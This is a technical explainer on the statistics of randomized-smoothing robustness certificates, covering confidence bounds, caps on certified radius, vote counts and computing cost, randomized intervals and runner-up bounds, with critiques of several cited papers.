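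With 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, Wilson's bound is lower than Clopper–Pearson's when the vote share exceeds about 0.675, which corresponds to radii above roughly 0.45σ. In that range, Wilson's bound cannot fail more often than Clopper–Pearson's. For shares between 1/2 and 0.675, Wilson's bound is slightly higher, and its failure rate can exceed α by about 1%.

This result depends on α. At α = 0.05, Wilson's bound at unanimity is about 1 − 2.71/n. If the true vote share is just below that, the bound fails with probability e^(−2.71), or 6.7%, instead of 5%. Switching to Wilson therefore gives a smaller radius where the bound is safe and breaks the guarantee elsewhere.

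### Averaging scores instead of votes

Hoeffding, Chernoff and empirical Bernstein bounds are useful when the operator averages the network's scores, as Lecuyer and colleagues mostly did, because Clopper–Pearson needs yes-or-no outcomes. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, average the scores over the noisy copies instead of counting votes, because a vote backed by a score of 51% counts as much as one backed by 99%.

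The Gaussian certificate also applies to a label's average score over the noisy copies, because a perturbation can lower that average no faster than it can lower a label probability of the same size. The scores for each noisy copy sum to 1, so a label whose average score is at least L keeps more than half of the total within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(L). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice as using Clopper–Pearson for votes and Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein for scores.

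Scores can vary far less than votes with the same average, and this reverses the ranking in the table. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the label a score of exactly 0.8, a perfect estimate would certify 0.84σ. The sample variance is zero, so empirical Bernstein certifies 0.78σ, compared with 0.68σ for Chernoff and 0.65σ for Hoeffding. Seldin explains that the Chernoff bound does poorly here because it treats each score as if it were a yes-or-no vote with the same average, and such votes have the largest variance possible for that average. He describes a remedy, the split-kl inequality, which divides the range of scores into K segments, bounds each one with the Chernoff method at α/K, and adds up the results.

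An operator can also turn scores back into votes without changing their average. For each noisy copy, the operator draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts a vote if the number is below the score. Clopper–Pearson then applies, but the random draws add variation, so the interval no longer benefits from how little the scores vary. In the example, a typical run gives 800 votes out of 1,000 and a radius of 0.70σ.

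With ordinary votes, all 1,000 of those copies would have chosen the label, and the unanimous count would certify a radius of 2.46σ. Averaging scores therefore doesn't always give a larger radius. It changes the smoothed classifier, and the new classifier's radii depend on how the scores behave under noise.

#### Using the whole distribution of scores

Kumar and colleagues certify that the average score stays above a chosen threshold, which also certifies the label when the threshold is 1/2 or more. Their baseline bounds the average score with Hoeffding's inequality and then applies the Gaussian certificate. Their improved method bounds the whole distribution of scores with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error in the share of samples above every score level at once. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, each share is within 0.0062 of its true value. The method then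 computes the worst case for each level separately and combines the results.

Suppose every sampled score is 0.55. The baseline certifies a radius of 0.11σ because it cannot rule out a network that scores 1 on slightly more than half of the noisy inputs and 0 on the rest. The improved method certifies 1.17σ because it establishes that nearly all noisy inputs score at least 0.55.

The experiments used Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, with 100,000 samples per image and α = 0.001. The distribution-based method certified clearly more images than the baseline, for example at a radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.25. Most of this gain does not come from replacing Hoeffding with a sharper interval. Even when Kumar and colleagues gave the baseline the best possible lower bound on the average score, in most cases it still could not beat their method.

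#### Choosing the scores to suit the interval

Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, replace Hoeffding with empirical Bernstein and then look for scores that balance a high average with low variance. They consider three ways to turn the network's raw outputs into scores. Softmax spreads the score over all labels, sparsemax sets many scores to zero, and hardmax gives the whole score to the top label, which is the same as voting. They combine these with 50 temperatures, which control how strongly the scores favor the top label. For each input, the method uses a small sample to pick the combination with the largest radius and a fresh sample to certify it, much as CERTIFY uses separate samples to guess the label and count the votes.

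They compared this with the same network certified by votes and Clopper–Pearson at α = 0.001. The figures are certified accuracies, the percentage of test images that a method classifies correctly and certifies at the given radius. Each figure uses the best of three noise levels for that radius.

| Dataset and samples per image | Radius | Votes, Clopper–Pearson | Chosen scores, empirical Bernstein |
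|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 | 0.5 | 58.25 | 60.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 | 1.0 | 29.91 | 32.35 |
| ImageNet, 10,000 | 1.0 | 51.55 | 53.85 |
| ImageNet, 10,000 | 1.5 | 36.04 | 36.04 |
| ImageNet, 10,000 | 3.0 | 14.01 | 14.31 |

The gains are modest, and they do not show that empirical Bernstein is the better interval, because on identical votes its lower bound cannot be higher than Clopper–Pearson's. The improvement must come from averaging something other than votes, which empirical Bernstein makes practical.

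The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier with the combination chosen at the original input. If the operator repeats the choice at a perturbed input, a different combination may win, and the certificate does not cover the label that combination returns. Fixing one combination for all inputs avoids this problem.

#### One bound on a difference

Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, addresses another source of loss. The standard approach to certifying the gap between the top two labels' average scores bounds every label's average separately and divides α among the bounds. Liang instead computes the top label's score minus the highest other score for each noisy copy, and bounds the average of that difference. This average never exceeds the gap between the average scores, so a lower bound on it is safe.

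The tests used CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and a betting-based interval method whose intervals remain valid after every sample. With 100 samples per image, the share of images certified to have a gap of at least 0.5 rose from 15.7% to 17.3%. With 500 samples, it rose from 32.2% to 32.9%. The gain is smaller with 500 samples because the intervals are narrower, so splitting α widens them less.

The paper's results for a second version of the method, which applies Φ⁻¹ to each score before averaging, need more caution. The reported gains are larger, with the certified share at the highest threshold rising from 25.9% to 34.7% with 100 samples. But the Gaussian theorem uses Φ⁻¹ of the average score, and the average of Φ⁻¹ can be greater. If half the scores are 0.6 and half are 0.99, Φ⁻¹ of the average is 0.82, while the average of Φ⁻¹ is 1.29. The paper approximates Φ⁻¹ by a truncated series that underestimates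 it, but this does not in general make up for the difference.

Liang's method for vote counts has a plainer problem. It bounds Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), which is twice the radius in units of σ. The Clopper–Pearson baseline certifies no images at 3.0 or above, which is consistent with a sample of 100 votes, where even a unanimous vote gives only 2.90. The new method certifies 53.8% of images up to 4.5, but no valid fixed rule can get more than 3.00 from 100 unanimous votes. If p_A were 0.98 and all other votes went to one label, the true value would be 4.11, yet 13% of runs would be unanimous and would support the false claim of 4.5.

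The paper also gives the empirical Bernstein inequality with ln(1/α), but Maurer and Pontil proved it with ln(2/α). Implementations should use the formula from Maurer and Pontil's paper.

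## Why is there a largest radius, and how many votes does a radius cost?

Suppose the base classifier returns A for every possible noisy copy of an input. The label probability is then 1, and no perturbation of any size changes the smoothed classifier's answer. CERTIFY still returns a finite radius, because it works from only n votes. A unanimous count gives the Clopper–Pearson bound L = α^(1/n), so the radius is

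R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

A unanimous count gives the highest bound, so this is the largest radius that n votes can certify for any input. Cohen and colleagues derive the cap from the same example, a constant classifier. No valid fixed rule can certify a larger radius from a unanimous count.

The table gives the largest possible radius for α = 0.001 and the radius when 99% of the votes agree, both in units of σ.

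| Votes | All votes agree (the cap) | 99% of votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 2.21 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 2.31 |

The right-hand column approaches 2.33σ, the radius for a label probability of exactly 0.99, and votes beyond 10,000 add little. The cap has no such limit, but it grows very slowly. With n unanimous votes, L is about 1 − ln(1/α)/n, or 1 − 6.9/n for α = 0.001. The radius R, in units of σ, is the distance at which the tail of the bell curve has shrunk to 1 − L. Since the tail shrinks roughly like e^(−R²/2), the number of votes has to grow roughly like e^(R²/2).

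Cohen and colleagues say that a 4σ radius takes about 10⁵ votes. The formula gives 218,000, so their figure has the right order of magnitude, but 100,000 votes are too few to certify 4σ on any input. Fewer than ten votes can never certify anything at α = 0.001, because α^(1/n) is then below 1/2.

### The price of a dissenting vote

With 100,000 votes, a single vote for another label lowers the radius from 3.81σ to 3.74σ, and a second lowers it to 3.69σ. The radius is 3.49σ with ten such votes, 3.00σ with a hundred and 2.29σ with a thousand. After a thousand, one more lowers it by only about 0.0004σ.

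The reason is the slope of the radius as a function of the probability p, which is

σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

where φ is the height of the bell curve. Moving a boundary outwards by a small distance adds a probability equal to that distance times the height of the curve there. Far out, where the curve is low, a small gain in probability therefore corresponds to a large distance. The slope is 2.5σ at p = 0.5, 5.7σ at 0.9, 37.5σ at 0.99, 297σ at 0.999 and about 2,500σ at 0.9999.

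Sampling error pulls the other way, since a vote share close to 1 varies little from run to run, but it does not shrink fast enough to compensate. The radius lost to sampling is roughly the margin of error times the slope:

3.09·σ·√(p(1 − p)/n)/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).

For 100,000 votes, this loss is 0.017σ at p = 0.9, 0.036σ at 0.99 and 0.092σ at 0.999. The approximation fails once a typical run has only a few dissenting votes, and the losses are then even larger. At p = 0.9999, a typical run has ten dissenting votes and the loss is 0.23σ. To reach the cap in half of all runs, an input needs a label probability of about 0.999993. If that probability were known exactly, the theorem would certify a radius of 4.35σ, so estimating it from votes loses more than half a σ even when all the votes agree.

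### The cliff at the end of robustness curves

Papers on certified robustness usually plot certified accuracy against the radius. For randomized smoothing, the curve declines gradually and then drops straight to zero. Cohen and colleagues and Voráček both attribute the drop to the cap on the radius.

Every image with a unanimous vote gets the same radius, however robust the smoothed classifier is at that image. With 100,000 votes, that radius is 3.81σ, and the next possible radius is 3.74σ. Certified accuracy therefore drops to zero at 3.81σ, and the height of this cliff is the percentage of test images that the classifier gets right with a unanimous vote. More votes would move the cliff to a larger radius. They would also lower it, because some of those images would get a dissenting vote.

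In a table in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020), an existing CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.12 has a certified accuracy of 62.44% at radius 0.25 and 0% at radius 0.50, which is above the standard cap of 0.46 for this σ. The paper's method tunes σ separately for each image, which also changes the cap. Starting from σ = 0.12, it certifies 40.88% of images at radius 0.50 after 100 tuning steps. Part of any such gain comes from the larger σ, which raises the cap even if the base classifier becomes no steadier.

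The cap also helps check published figures. The summary table in Cohen and colleagues' paper lists σ = 0.5 as the best noise level at radius 2.0 on ImageNet, with a certified accuracy of 19%. Under their standard settings, σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.91, so the 19% was presumably obtained with σ = 1.

Their projections for other numbers of votes need care for a related reason. They assume the proportions of the votes would stay the same, so 100,000 unanimous votes become a million unanimous votes and the radius rises from 3.81σ to 4.35σ. But an input with a label probability of 0.999993 gets 100,000 unanimous votes about half the time. In a million votes, it would typically get seven for other labels, and the radius would be 4.11σ.

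### Why α matters little and n matters much

Near the cap, L falls short of 1 by about ln(1/α)/n. This gap is inversely proportional to the number of votes n but depends on α only through its logarithm. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the logarithm, which has the same effect as halving the number of votes. With 100,000 votes, that change lowers the cap from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Keeping α at one in a thousand and reducing the votes by the same factor, to 100, lowers the cap to 1.50σ.

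Below the cap, α matters even less. For 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the same change in α reduces the radius from 2.29σ to 2.27σ. Cohen and colleagues varied α on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to it.

An operator therefore gains little by accepting more risk. Raising α tenfold to 0.01 lifts the cap only to 3.91σ. For the same reason, a union bound that divides α among a few statements barely reduces the radius of any of them.

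### Noise for which the votes hardly matter

The steep slope comes from the Gaussian noise. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) studied noise drawn uniformly between −λ and λ in every coordinate. It protects against perturbations of limited ℓ1 size, meaning the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. In the form that *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) gives, the smoothed classifier keeps its label for every perturbation with an ℓ1 size below

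2λ(p − 1/2).

The noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, and a perturbation shifts the cube. A shift of d along one coordinate leaves a fraction d/(2λ) of the old cube uncovered. For a perturbation spread over several coordinates, the uncovered fraction is at most the perturbation's ℓ1 size divided by 2λ. In the worst case, the classifier returns A everywhere in the uncovered part and nowhere in the newly covered part. The probability of A then falls from p by the uncovered fraction, so A keeps its majority as long as that fraction is below p − 1/2.

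This radius increases linearly with p and reaches its maximum, λ, at p = 1. With 100 unanimous votes, the certified radius is 0.87λ. With 1,000 it is 0.99λ, and with 100,000 it is only about 0.0001λ below the maximum. Lowering α to one in a million reduces the last radius by about another 0.0001λ. Voráček accordingly calls the role of α minor for Gaussian noise and negligible for ℓ1 certificates.

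The radius cannot exceed λ, no matter how many votes are counted. Even a label probability of exactly 1 implies nothing about points outside the cube, and *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* calls the radius inadequate for this reason. A larger radius requires a wider cube, which makes the noisy copies harder to classify.

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) shows how to compute ℓ1 certificates without sampling. Earlier work with uniform noise had used 64 votes to guess the label and 100,000 to bound its probability. The 2021 method replaces this noise with a scheme that has few enough possible outcomes to evaluate them all. The probabilities are then exact, so the certificate needs neither votes nor α. Nobody has a comparable method for Gaussian noise and an arbitrary network, so in that case the operator still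 has to decide how many votes to draw.

### How much radius do fewer votes lose?

Most inputs have radii well below the cap, so the average radius over a test set depends less on n than the cap does. Seferis, Kollias and Burton (2023) reported in *Randomized Smoothing (almost) in Real Time?* that drawing at least a hundred times fewer votes reduces the average radius less than one might expect. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) derived a formula for this reduction in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100x Sample Efficiency*.

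They start by replacing the Clopper–Pearson bound with the Wald bound. Their z is the two-sided value, 3.29 for α = 0.001, whereas CERTIFY's one-sided bound corresponds to 3.09. The stricter value suits their algorithm, which picks the label from the same votes that it uses for the bound. Next they replace Φ⁻¹ with an approximation that Haim Shore published in 1982:

Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ [p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135]/0.1975, for p of at least 1/2.

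At p = 0.99 it gives 2.34 instead of 2.33. Keeping only the largest term in 1/√n, they find that the average radius with n votes, as a fraction of the average radius with unlimited votes, is about

1 − 1.64·z/√n.

For α = 0.001, the formula predicts 46% of the full radius with 100 votes, 83% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000. These percentages are the same at every noise level because the noise level cancels out.

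The constant 1.64 is based on the assumption that most label probabilities lie above 0.8 and that the relative loss is nearly the same for all of them. Under the normal approximation, the constant should be √(p(1 − p)) divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p))·Φ⁻¹(p). This is 1.70 at p = 0.8, 1.33 at 0.9 and 1.61 at 0.99, so 1.64 is a fair approximation up to p = 0.99. But the correct value rises to 3.0 at 0.999 and 6.8 at 0.9999, so the formula understates the loss for the inputs with the largest radii. Shore's approximation hides part of the problem, because it gives 5.06 at p = 1, where Φ⁻¹ is infinite. For fewer than 30 votes, the formula predicts a negative radius.

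It works reasonably well as a guide to averages. Seferis and colleagues measured these average radii on CIFAR-10 with the networks that Cohen and colleagues released. The radii here are Euclidean lengths, not multiples of σ.

| σ | 100 votes | 1,000 votes | 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.238 |
| 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 |
| 0.50 | 0.276 | 0.430 | 0.501 |
| 1.00 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 |

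Reducing the number of votes from 10,000 to 1,000 shrinks the average radius by 13% to 19%, while the formula predicts 12%. Reducing it to 100 shrinks the average radius by 45% to 49%, while the formula predicts 51%. The loss at 1,000 votes depends slightly on σ, although the formula predicts that it doesn't. It is largest for σ = 0.12, where the average radius is about 2σ, and smallest for σ = 1, where the average radius is about 0.5σ. This pattern would be expected if inputs with large radii, in units of σ, lose the most.

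The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because the last column, labelled 10,000 votes, probably reports 100,000. With σ = 0.25, the average radius is 0.208 for 100 votes, 0.333 for 1,000 and 0.477 in the last column. The paper's text compares 100,000 votes with 100. A 43% rise in the average radius from 1,000 votes to 10,000 would also be surprising, since the cap rises by only 30%.

#### The same formula for vision-language models

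*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* applies the formula to models that answer questions about an image. The operator keeps a harmful request fixed, adds noise with σ = 0.5 to the accompanying image and lets the model answer. A separate language model labels each answer harmful or harmless, and each label is one vote. A certificate for "harmless" means no small change to the image can make most answers harmful.

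With LLaVA 1.6 as the model and Gemma 2 as the judge, the average radius from 100 votes was about 60% of the radius from 1,000 votes and about half of the radius from 10,000. The formula predicts 56% and 49%. Certified accuracy fell less: with 80 to 100 votes, it was about 10% lower than with 1,000 and about 15% lower than with 10,000. The paper's estimate limits the average loss to about z/√n, which would have allowed a drop of up to a third at 100 votes.

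The paper also relaxes the formula's assumption from label probabilities above 0.8 to those above 0.7, but keeps the constant at 1.64, which should be about 2.5 at p = 0.7. This has little effect on the averages because probabilities that low give small radii.

The formula is most useful for deciding how to allocate votes among inputs. For one request, the model gave mostly harmful answers, so no certificate was possible, and a few votes would have been enough to predict that. Seferis and colleagues also suggest profiling a classifier with 100 votes per input and extrapolating to more votes, which gives a forecast but not a certificate.

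### What the votes cost in computing time

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 image in 15 seconds and an ImageNet image in 110 seconds, using 100,000 votes per image on a single consumer graphics card. Returning an ImageNet label from 100 votes, without a radius, took 0.15 seconds. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, used the 2019 figure to estimate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds per image in 2026, which would give a similar total of about 1,700 hours.

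*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) reports 9.82 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for 100,000 votes, which matches the timing from Lin and colleagues. At that speed, collecting the fewest votes that can certify each radius would take the following times, if every vote agrees.

| Radius | Votes needed | Time per CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 | under 0.01 seconds |
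| 2σ | 301 | 0.03 seconds |
| 3σ | 5,114 | 0.5 seconds |
| 4σ | 218,000 | 21 seconds |
| 5σ | 24 million | 39 minutes |
| 6σ | 7 billion | 8 days |

Faster hardware shortens these times but barely raises the practical limit, because going from 4σ to 5σ multiplies the votes needed by 110. Raising σ gives the same radius with far fewer votes, if the base classifier can tolerate the extra noise. A radius of 1.0 needs 218,000 unanimous votes when σ is 0.25 (a radius of 4σ), but only 301 when σ is 0.5 (a radius of 2σ).

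Votes take much longer with large generative models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* reports that up to 50 votes take about 1.6 seconds on four A100 GPUs, because the hardware processes them in parallel in roughly the time of a single answer. A hundred votes took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took 38 seconds. At that rate, 100,000 votes would take about an hour for each request. An operator who stops at 1,000 votes cannot certify a radius larger than 2.46σ, even if the model refuses every time.

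Not every input needs the maximum number of votes. Park and colleagues compared two schemes that vary the number of votes by input, and on CIFAR-10 these used an average of 5,883 and 7,281 of the 10,000 votes allowed. Their own method trains a network to predict the label probability in a single pass, but it gives a different kind of guarantee.

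## Can a randomized interval recover what Clopper–Pearson wastes?

The Clopper–Pearson bound leaves part of the failure probability α unused, especially when the votes are nearly unanimous. Voráček recovers it by adding one random number to the calculation, an idea that W. L. Stevens proposed for binomial data in 1950. The resulting bound has coverage of exactly 1 − α. But this increases the certified radius only slightly, and making the certificate depend on a random number creates other problems.

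### Counting a fraction of the observed outcome

For the ordinary bound, the operator looks for the value of p at which k or more votes have probability α. For the randomized bound, the operator also draws a number W uniformly between 0 and 1, and counts only the fraction W of the probability of exactly k votes. The bound L is the value of p that solves

P(more than k votes) + W · P(exactly k votes) = α.

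With W = 1 this is the ordinary equation for k votes, and with W = 0 it is the one for k + 1 votes. For any W in between, the left side is a weighted average of the two tail probabilities. Both rise with p, so for counts from 1 to n − 1 the equation has a single solution, which can be found by binary search.

The left side is never greater than the probability of k or more votes, so it cannot reach α at a lower p, and the randomized bound is never below the ordinary one. It is also never above the ordinary bound for k + 1 votes, so the draw raises the bound by at most as much as one extra vote for the label would. *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability* (Kabaila, 2013) describes Stevens's construction as adding a random fraction (here 1 − W) to the count, so that 99,000 votes might become 99,000.37.

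### Why the coverage is exact

Suppose the true label probability is p. We can divide a line from 0 to 1 into one segment for each possible count, ordered from n on the left to 0 on the right, with each segment as long as its count's probability under p. The segment for k then runs from P(more than k votes) to P(k or more votes). The observed count is k with probability equal to the length of that segment, and W gives a uniformly random position within it. The resulting point is therefore uniform on the whole line, and its position is the left side of the equation, evaluated at the true p.

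The left side increases with the candidate value, so L exceeds the true p exactly when the left side at p is below α. This happens when the random point lands in the first α of the line, which has probability α. The argument holds for every p below 1, and at p = 1 no bound can be too high.

The ordinary bound fails only if the whole segment of the observed count lies within the first α of the line. When a segment straddles α, the ordinary bound wastes the part to the left of α, and the randomized bound uses it. Voráček's proof treats the straddling count separately from those above and below it, and reaches the same result. (The paper prints the inequality that defines the straddling count the wrong way round.)

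In the earlier example with two votes and α = 0.05, the ordinary bound had 100% coverage at p = 0.5. At that p, the label gets both votes with probability 0.25. The randomized bound is then √(0.05/W), which exceeds 0.5 when W is below 0.2, so it fails with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

At p = 0.1, where the ordinary coverage was 99%, the bound can fail in two cases. The label gets both votes with probability 0.01, and the bound is then always too high. It gets one vote with probability 0.18, and the bound is then too high if 0.01 + 0.18W < 0.05, that is, if W < 0.222. The total probability of failure is 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.222 = 0.05.

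### Why no valid bound does better

Voráček also proves that the randomized bound is optimal. For any value q below the true label probability p, no bound with coverage of at least 1 − α exceeds q more often than the randomized bound does. The randomized bound therefore gives the operator the best chance of issuing a certificate whose radius requires a label probability above q.

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, as does the proof of the Gaussian theorem. Any lower bound gives a test of q, in which the operator rejects q if the bound lies above it. If the bound is valid, the operator rejects a true q with probability at most α. Within that limit, the operator wants rejection to be as likely as possible when the true value is p. By the lemma, the operator should reject on the counts with the highest ratio of probability under p to probability under q, adding counts until the probability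 of rejection under q reaches α. This ratio grows with the number of votes for the label, so the order is n, n − 1, n − 2 and so on.

Usually the last count's probability under q is larger than what remains of α. A fixed rule has to leave that count out, but a randomized rule can reject q on it part of the time, and W sets how often. Since the order of the counts is the same for every p above q, the same rule is best against all of them. Geyer and Meeden (2005), in *Fuzzy and Randomized Confidence Intervals and P-Values*, start from the same fact, that the most powerful one-tailed tests for binomial data are randomized.

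### How much radius the draw adds

For most inputs the gain is negligible. At 99,000 votes out of 100,000, one more vote would add about 0.0004σ to the certified radius, so W cannot add more than that. At 99,999 votes the limit is 0.07σ.

When the votes are unanimous, a higher count is impossible and the equation reduces to W · pⁿ = α. If W exceeds α, the bound is

L = (α/W)^(1/n),

which is the ordinary bound for a failure probability of α/W. If W is α or less, no p below 1 is high enough, so the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite. The table gives the radius from unanimous votes in units of σ, for α = 0.001.

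| W | 100 votes | 100,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ordinary bound) | 1.50 | 3.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 3.84 |
| 0.1 | 1.70 | 3.91 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 4.07 |
| 0.002 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| 0.001 or less | infinite | infinite |

The median draw is 0.5, so with 100,000 unanimous votes the median radius rises only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. The Clopper–Pearson bound reaches 3.84σ with 11% more votes, if those are also unanimous. At the speed Lin and colleagues measured, the additional votes take about one second for a CIFAR-10 image.

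Voráček compared the two bounds on CIFAR-10 with a pretrained ResNet-110, a 110-layer image network, using σ = 0.12, α = 0.001 and every twentieth test image, 500 in all. The curves of certified accuracy differ most at the largest radii, where the ordinary curve drops to zero. The paper shows the gain only as a plot, but the formula gives its likely size. With 100,000 votes, the ordinary curve ends at a radius of 0.457. With the randomized bound, about half of the images with unanimous votes would keep their certificate at 0.461, a tenth at 0.469 and a hundredth at 0.489.

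### Infinite radii

No finite number of votes can establish an infinite radius, but the coverage guarantee still holds because it limits only how often the procedure errs. W is at most α in one draw out of a thousand, so on any given input an infinite radius appears in at most one run out of a thousand. The ordinary bound is never too high when p is above 0.99993. To fail with probability exactly α there, the randomized bound must sometimes be too high when the votes are unanimous.

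A user may still object that the failure rate of one in a thousand is an average over draws of W, and the operator can see which W was drawn. Take an input with a label probability of 0.999993, which gets unanimous votes in about half of all runs. The bound is too high when the votes are unanimous and W is below about 0.002, which happens once in a thousand runs. But if the operator has already drawn W = 0.0005, the bound will be infinite, and therefore too high, in about half of all runs. If the operator has drawn W = 0.3, the bound cannot be too high for this input.

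Kabaila makes the same objection to randomized intervals in general. The distribution of W does not depend on p, and many statisticians hold that an analyst should condition on the observed value of such a quantity. Conditioning on W leads back to an interval based on the count alone.

The operator can remove the infinite radii and keep the guarantee by reporting the ordinary 3.81σ whenever W is α or less. Lowering a valid bound never makes it fail more often, but it does push coverage back above 1 − α for p close to 1. Anyone who reports an average certified radius needs such a fix, because a single infinite radius makes the average infinite.

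### Should a certificate depend on an extra draw?

Two analysts who apply a randomized interval to the same votes will report different radii. Thulin (2014), in *On split sample and randomized confidence intervals for binomial proportions*, calls this the main objection to randomized intervals. The disagreement can be large in small samples. With 2 successes in 10 trials, the upper end of Stevens's two-sided interval can vary by 0.111, almost a quarter of the interval's average length. With 40 successes in 200 trials, it can vary by 0.005, less than 5% of the length.

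The natural reply is that certification is already random. Cohen and colleagues state their guarantee over the randomness in CERTIFY, and W is just one more random number on top of 100,000 random noise patterns. Two operators who draw their own votes for the same image will get different radii even with the ordinary bound. At a label probability of 0.99, sampling typically moves the radius by about 0.012σ, thirty times the most W could add.

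People also make this sort of reply by pointing to the bootstrap and other simulation methods. Thulin answers that more computing can make the randomness of those methods as small as the analyst likes, but cannot do the same for a randomized interval at a fixed n. In certification, the operator can usually draw more votes, which shrinks the effect of W on most inputs. Drawing more votes does not help when the votes are unanimous, because the chance of an infinite radius is then α for every n.

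Redrawing W is a more serious problem. An operator who dislikes a radius can draw a new W almost instantly and keep the best result, and a reader cannot tell from the published radius how many draws the operator made. If the votes are unanimous, a thousand draws have a 63% chance of producing at least one infinite radius. An operator can also cheat with the ordinary bound by redrawing the votes, but each attempt takes 100,000 runs of the network and cannot give a radius above 3.81σ.

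Committing to W in advance would prevent both the disagreement and the redrawing. Kabaila imagines a website on which a reputable organisation issues each project a value from a physical source of randomness, such as electronic noise, and permanently lists the users, projects and values. An operator could take a seed from such a registry and generate both the noise and W from it, so anyone with the network could reproduce the radius. Each input should have its own W. If a whole test set shared one value, each certificate would still have the right failure probability, but in one run out of a thousand every image with unanimous votes would get an infinite radius. Committing to W in advance does not remove the objection about treating W as given, because the user can still see that the draw was unlucky.

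#### Alternatives to a fresh random number

An operator can also derive W from the votes. Kabaila analyses a method that Korn published in 1987, which ranks all the orders in which k votes for the label could fall among n votes. The rank of the observed order replaces the random number. It behaves much like a uniform draw because all orders are equally likely given the count. Since the rank is computed from the votes, two analysts with the same sequence of votes get the same bound. Thulin objects that reading the votes from right to left can give a different bound. A worse drawback for certification is that unanimous votes have only one possible order, so Korn's method returns the ordinary bound in the case where randomization would have improved it the most.

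Instead of choosing a value of W, Geyer and Meeden report the results for all values as a single "fuzzy" confidence interval. For 100,000 unanimous votes, such a report would give 3.81σ full weight, 3.84σ a weight of one half, and 3.91σ a weight of one tenth. A user who needs a yes-or-no answer at a particular radius would still have to decide what a weight of one half means.

Agresti and Gottard, in *Comment*, recommend the mid-P interval as a compromise that scientists can understand more easily. It always sets W to 1/2, so it would return 3.84σ whenever all 100,000 votes are unanimous. Because W is fixed, this larger radius breaks the guarantee. If p is just below the mid-P bound for a unanimous count, the bound is too high with probability 2α.

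### What later papers use

Voráček also uses the randomized bound in one of the paper's confidence sequences, which let an operator stop sampling early. Several later papers on randomized smoothing still use the ordinary bound. Park and colleagues test an early-stopping method inspired by Voráček, but compute its final radius with ordinary Clopper–Pearson. Delattre and colleagues compare a new interval method for several classes with the ordinary bound, not the randomized one. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues still based their certificates on ordinary Clopper–Pearson bounds, as did *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026).

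Lin and colleagues credit Voráček with optimal confidence intervals but include only a confidence sequence in their experiments. For their own method, they use the Clopper–Pearson formula with α/2 instead of α. When the votes are unanimous, this reduces the certified radius by about as much as randomizing the interval typically increases it.

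## Should the runner-up class get its own bound?

CERTIFY sets the runner-up's upper bound U to 1 − L, which is higher than necessary when the votes for other classes are spread over several labels. Computing U from the runner-up's own votes can then give a larger radius. It can also certify inputs for which p_A is below 1/2, where setting U to 1 − L certifies nothing.

The upper bound on the runner-up's probability is one minus the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of getting any other label, so it needs no new statistical method. But the certificate now depends on two bounds, either of which can fail, so they have to share the allowed error probability α.

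### What the second bound gains and costs

The table gives radii in units of σ for 10,000 votes, 1,000 classes and α = 0.001. In the first two columns, the remaining votes go to labels with no more votes than the runner-up.

| Method | 45% and 20% | 60% and 10% | All votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bound, U = 1 − L | abstains | 0.21 | 3.20 |
| Two bounds, α/2 each | 0.31 | 0.72 | 3.17 |
| A bound for every class, α/1,000 each | 0.29 | 0.70 | 2.99 |

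When the top class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, giving the runner-up its own bound more than triples the radius. It can also increase a large radius. If 99,000 of 100,000 votes go to the top class and the other 1,000 split equally between two labels, the radius rises from 2.29σ to 2.41σ.

When the votes are unanimous, or all the dissenting votes go to one label, the second bound brings no gain and the operator loses a little radius by halving α. The runner-up never has more votes than all the labels other than the top class combined, so at the same failure probability U is never above 1 − L. The operator therefore loses at most the difference between the one-bound radii at α and α/2, which is 0.03σ with 10,000 votes and 0.02σ with 100,000.

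If an operator computes both radii from the same votes and reports the larger, the failure probability can be as high as 1.5α, because the one-bound radius uses all of α and the runner-up's bound adds another α/2. The operator can avoid this by using the pilot votes to choose the method as well as the guess.

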